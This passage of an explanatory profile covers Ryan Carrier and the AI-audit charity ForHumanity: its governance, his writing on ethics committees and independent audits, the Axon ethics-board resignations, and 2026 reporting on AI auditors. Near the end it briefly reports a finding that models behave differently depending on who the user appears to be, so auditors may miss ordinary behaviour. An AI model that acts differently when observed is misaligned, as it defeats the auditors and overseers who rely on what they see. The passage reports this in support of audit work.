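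Carrier's holding both posts can reasonably be defended. He insists most on auditors being independent of the companies they audit, and ForHumanity does no audits itself. Founders of small charities often hold both posts because no one else has the time. The other four directors in the 2024 return (Banowit, Adam Leon Smith, Jacqueline Hughes and Enrico Panai) were unpaid, gave about four hours a week each, and together could outvote him. An outside accountant prepared the return.

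The board's current membership is less certain. ForHumanity's undated board page lists Carrier, Banowit and Panai, along with Shea Brown, Sundar Narayanan, Cari Miller and Jo Stansfield, who are not in the 2024 return. The page may be older than the return, because its biography of Carrier omits the auditor's certificate he gained in 2022, but ForHumanity may not have updated his entry. Five of the six other directors on the page work as consultants or advisers to companies, mostly on ethics, compliance or inclusion. They know the subject, but rules that require more of companies would also create work for their profession.

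Neither Carrier nor ForHumanity appears to have publicly addressed the objection to his combined posts. His closest known remark is that ForHumanity offers its rules "humbly" and submits to the authority of governments and regulators. A regulator's review would check the quality of the rules but not how Carrier runs the charity, and there is no sign yet that any regulator has completed one. ForHumanity could resolve most of the objection at no cost by letting another director become chair.

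## Carrier's writing, speaking and advisory work

Someone inside each company has to make the decisions that ForHumanity's auditors would check. In *The Rise of the Ethics Committee*, Carrier (2021) argued that this person should often be a trained ethicist.

He began with the wording of laws. The GDPR restricts automated decisions that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on people, and under Britain's code for online services, companies should consider the best interests of the child. An engineer cannot look up what these phrases mean for a particular product. Carrier called such wording "soft law", a term lawyers normally use for guidelines and declarations that nobody can directly enforce. He extended it to binding laws when it is still hard to predict how courts will apply them. This usage is confusing, but the problem is real, because a company can still break a law whose wording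 is vague.

Carrier thought companies usually left these questions to the wrong people, designers and developers who have no training in ethics and have a stake in the product. A team that has spent a year on a system will be reluctant to find it unnecessary. He wanted companies to pass every "instance of ethical choice" to ethics officers, who would decide it using the company's published code of ethics and disclose the result. His working list of such choices included whether a system is necessary and proportionate, whose views to seek, and how to test whether the system is valid and reliable.

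Testing belongs on this list because it takes judgement as well as statistics. Carrier gave Pondering AI a clearer example in 2025. A model's behaviour can drift after a company has sold it, and no law sets a limit on that drift. A statistician can measure the drift, but someone still has to decide when the product is no longer what the customer agreed to buy.

Carrier called most existing ethics committees "window dressing" and blamed the companies, not the committees' members. Google had recently ended the employment of two prominent AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and had earlier abandoned an ethics panel. He predicted that people would look back on this as a turning point, because companies would come to see ethical failures as a threat to profit and hire experts to prevent them. About three years later, he told MIT Sloan Management Review that large technology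 companies had "fired entire teams associated with risk management and responsible AI", so by his own account the change he predicted had not yet reached the biggest companies.

### The article in Nature Machine Intelligence

Carrier's best-placed publication is an article of 2021 in the research journal Nature Machine Intelligence. He was one of 20 authors, among them researchers at NASA and Microsoft and a former chairman of the American transport safety board. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, proposed three measures for systems whose failure could do serious harm, such as self-driving cars, medical devices and trading programs:

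- Assessments. Before a system goes into use, its developer lists the risks, reduces them where possible, and consults the range of people it might affect.
- Audit trails. The system records what it does and in what circumstances, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses.
- Adherence. The system follows the rules of each place and industry where it operates. A robot that cares for people at home might have to meet both a city's privacy rules and national health regulations.

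They expected insurers, courts and government agencies to enforce the audits. One of their examples shows why an insurer might want to. A garage repairs a flat tyre on a self-driving car, the repair throws off the sensors, and the car crashes. The insurer has to work out whether the garage, the carmaker or the owner was at fault, and could use a log of the sensor readings to see when they changed.

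Falco and colleagues conceded that auditors of AI were not then legally liable for false reports and mainly risked their reputations, so the liability that ForHumanity's system relies on was still an aspiration. They also preferred incentives, such as tax benefits, to mandatory audits while regulators were still learning about the risks. In its 2023 manual, ForHumanity took the firmer position that audits should be mandatory.

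The article gave Carrier's idea a wider range of supporters than ForHumanity's own papers could. Its endorsement was only partly independent, since the first two authors, Falco and Shneiderman, declared that they were ForHumanity fellows. The article also reported no trial of the framework. In UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021), a news item from his institute at the University of Maryland, Shneiderman said the framework would "require testing and refinement".

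### Comments to the American standards agency

In September 2021, ForHumanity responded to a public request from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was preparing a framework for managing AI risk. Anyone could respond, so the document records what Carrier wanted but does not mean the agency had chosen him as an adviser.

Carrier and colleagues asked the agency to count harm to individuals, society and the environment as well as to the company. They wanted companies to disclose residual risk. They recommended three committees, for algorithmic risk, ethics and children's data, all reporting to the chief executive. The agency had said the framework should be flexible, risk-based, outcome-based and cost-effective, and the group wanted it to be auditable too.

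Their most original proposal was for systems that spread quickly. A company would track measures such as a system's market share and how much authority people gave it, and would have to reassess the risks whenever one passed a set threshold. A chatbot that is harmless with a thousand users might need reassessing when it has a hundred million. More than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they named large language models as one kind of system to treat this way.

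The agency published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and parts of it resemble what ForHumanity had asked for. The framework covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. It recommends that companies document residual risks for buyers and users, and involve independent assessors, or staff who did not build the system, in regular reviews. But it has no binary rules, certified auditors or compulsory ethics committees, and organisations use it voluntarily, according to the University of Virginia's *Charting a safer path for AI*. The overlap is weak evidence that ForHumanity influenced the framework, because many others sent comments and these ideas were already common in risk management.

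### Panels, podcasts and conferences

Carrier is on an expert panel about responsible AI that MIT Sloan Management Review runs with the consultancy BCG. This is his only outside role that another organisation confirms. The panellists vote on a statement and explain their votes, so the panel is more like an expert survey than an advisory committee.

Carrier's profile records a single vote. He disagreed that organisations were sufficiently expanding their risk management to deal with AI, as did 62% of the panel, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*. The article is undated, but a blog post, *Risk Management and AI* (2024), had quoted it by April 2024. Carrier's reasons would have justified choosing "strongly disagree", which was also an option. He wrote that companies "pay lip service" to safety while quietly working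 to subvert policy and standards.

ForHumanity's biography of Carrier lists no outside advisory posts. In 2021 ForHumanity wrote that its fellows sat on working groups at international, European and British standards bodies, but it did not say whether Carrier did. It also wrote that it had offered its knowledge to the EU, the Federal Reserve and the American employment discrimination agency, which is different from being appointed by them. Any seat on a standards committee or government expert group would need to be confirmed in that body's records.

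He has often been a podcast guest, mostly on programmes for people who already work with AI. In February 2022 he discussed audits with Byford on the Machine Ethics podcast. The podcast's website shows 219 plays and downloads of the episode, which presumably excludes listeners on other apps. In MOSTLY AI's *Episode 37*, he explained how companies could prepare for audits and the EU's AI Act. On Lunchtime BABLing's *Why Algorithm Auditing Needs Standards*, he talked to Shea Brown, whom ForHumanity's website lists as a director. AI Data & Analytics Network listed him as a speaker for its Responsible AI Summit and for an AI security event, using ForHumanity's biography of him both times.

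In *How Do We Audit AI?*, Reid Blackman, an ethics consultant and friend of Carrier's, recalled that Carrier had once told him to stop calling his client work "audits". In ForHumanity's terms, Blackman was doing assessments, which a consultant carries out for a client to whatever standard the two agree on, while an auditor works on the public's behalf. The distinction matters commercially because a company can advertise a friendly assessment as an "audit" and few customers will know the difference.

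### Regulation and the disclosure of risk

Carrier explained his views on regulation most fully in his interview with Nevala on *Pondering AI*, released on 19 March 2025. He compared AI with cars in the 1920s and airliners in the 1940s, which people used at their own risk until enough deaths led to safety rules. He said that regulation might delay a product from February to May, but that there was "no evidence" that it stifles innovation.

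The GDPR did more than delay apps. The economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues estimated in 2022 that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Many of those apps may have been worthless or intrusive, so the law could still have done more good than harm.

Carrier also argued that compliance costs far less than being caught. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas 1.4 billion dollars over its use of biometric data. He was certain that proper controls would have cost less, and thought they would probably have cost under a tenth as much, though he gave no figures. He admitted that he didn't know what Meta had earned from the data. If it earned 5 billion dollars, the sum he used for illustration, it would still have been 3.6 billion ahead after paying Texas. Carrier said directors, shareholders and users should refuse to accept fines as a cost of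 doing business. This is a reasonable moral position, but it leaves the financial incentive in place.

Carrier thinks three forces change companies: laws, lawsuits and customers. He puts most faith in customers, but they can choose well only if they know the risks, so he wants companies to disclose residual risk the way American drug advertisements list side effects. The Food and Drug Administration requires those advertisements to state the main risks clearly but doesn't set a fixed share of the time for this, although Carrier said it reserves half of a one-minute advertisement. He imagined OpenAI having to announce at ChatGPT's launch that the chatbot makes up sources and is not designed for medical diagnosis or legal briefs.

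OpenAI warned users on ChatGPT's early opening screen that the chatbot might produce incorrect information, but lawyers still filed briefs citing cases it had invented. Nevala raised a similar objection with Carrier: people forget a warning as a session goes on, and the developer of a general-purpose model may say it cannot foresee every use. Carrier suggested keeping the full contract for those who want it, adding a plain-language summary, and showing "just in time" notices when a user is about to do something risky. An auditor could test whether the notices appear. This approach is more promising than the comparison with drugs, because a drug company learns the side effects of one product, at set doses, from clinical trials, while a chatbot has no set use. A warning about legal citations is therefore most likely to help someone who has just asked for a citation.

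After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in favour of independent audits, Carrier said the company had "no chance in hell" of passing one. He cited no inspection of OpenAI, so this is an outsider's opinion. It is also less damning than it sounds, because under ForHumanity's all-or-nothing rules a company without the required ethics committee would fail however safe its models were.

### The resignations at Axon

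Carrier believes that members of an ethics committee should advise the company rather than campaign. In his view, a company may choose its own moral framework within the law, and the committee should explain how a decision would affect that framework. Members should keep their work confidential, as a therapist does. Those who cannot accept the outcome should leave quietly and may then campaign.

His example of how not to do it was Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. Carrier described Axon as a surveillance drone company. He said that after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, potential customers asked its chief executive why he did not put Tasers on the drones. According to Carrier, the "entire ethics board became activists" and walked out when they should have advised the chief executive.

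The people involved disagree on almost every point. Axon was called Taser until 2017, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, imagined a Taser drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre in a 2019 book, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon's ethics board considered the project for more than a year. In May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial, in which police would have used the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. It also specified controls in case Axon went ahead.

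On 2 June Smith announced a much larger plan, to station the drones in schools and other public places under constant camera surveillance. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a later report by the resigning members, confirms that the board had never evaluated this use. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June.

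The resigning members gave their reasons in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). For years they had warned Axon against real-time surveillance, which they expected to harm communities of colour in particular. They saw no realistic chance that the drones would solve mass shootings, and many of them felt that Axon was trading on recent tragedies. Axon had also broken its commitment to consult them. They wrote that they had always understood their role as advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, though it had followed it at other times, for instance by keeping facial recognition out of its products.

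The members did advise, and Smith bypassed them, so Carrier is wrong that they resigned when they should have advised. Smith's complaint was closer to Carrier's. He called it "unfortunate" that they had withdrawn before he could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

Later events give Carrier's wider argument some support. Axon had not paused the project after the board's vote, but it did so temporarily after the resignations. It then set up a new advisory council under one of its own executives, and in July 2023 it bought a Belgian drone maker. The nine who resigned might have had some say in these decisions if they had stayed, though Smith's conduct in June 2022 gives little reason to think so.

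A quiet departure would also have had a drawback. The board had been preparing a public report on the drone, and its members valued being able to tell legislators and the public what Axon was planning, which a confidential adviser cannot do. In his 2021 paper, Carrier himself wanted outsiders to see and criticise companies' ethical choices. He may think the company and its auditor should make this disclosure, which would be a consistent position. But that approach works only where a company has agreed to an audit or the law requires one.

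### Weak tests and the demand for auditors

Nevala told Carrier about a LinkedIn post by Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for organising public tests of AI systems. Chowdhury welcomed the growing interest in assessing AI but thought the methods lacked rigour. Her worry, which also applies to audits, was a "false hope of remedy", where people believe that someone has dealt with a problem when nobody has.

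Carrier agreed, and gave the example of outliers, data points that do not fit the general pattern. Data scientists often remove them to make a model more accurate, but the outliers may be people with disabilities or members of small minorities. Suppose a hiring program judges 900 of 980 typical applicants correctly, but only 8 of 20 applicants with disabilities. Its accuracy for all 1,000 people is 90.8%. If the company leaves the 20 out of its test, the measured accuracy rises to 91.8%, even though the program still misjudges most applicants with disabilities.

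This is a good example of poor testing by companies, but it doesn't fully answer Chowdhury, who also worried about the methods outside evaluators use. An audit rule that requires a bias test has the same weakness as the rule on automation bias training, because a company can pass with a bad test. Its certificate would then create the false hope she described. ForHumanity does ask for evidence that a system is valid and reliable, but how well this prevents the problem depends largely on whether its auditors can recognise a bad test.

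Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that six of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, though the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. None of the 2026 articles cited here appears to mention Carrier or ForHumanity, but they bear on his case. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of the strongest models. The nonprofit lab Transluce had reported in August that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, so an auditor may not see a model's ordinary behaviour. ForHumanity's rules may not help much here, because in 2021 it excluded most testing of finished systems from its audits, apart from checks of validity and reliability. Irwin (2026),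 in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, also reported a shortage of people with the right skills. ForHumanity's courses cover only some of those skills.

The reporting on who pays the auditors supports Carrier's insistence on independence but suggests that his safeguards may be too weak. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, noted that the White House agreement doesn't define independence, so a firm might review controls it had helped design. Desai's own company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but ForHumanity's rules also forbid auditors from reviewing their own work in this way. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more radical change, in which a federal body would assign auditors to companies and pay them from industry fees. Carrier would still let a company pay its own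 auditor. Even auditors who take no money from the companies can have their independence questioned. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it accepts no funding from the leading labs, but Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported criticism of its staff's personal ties to them.
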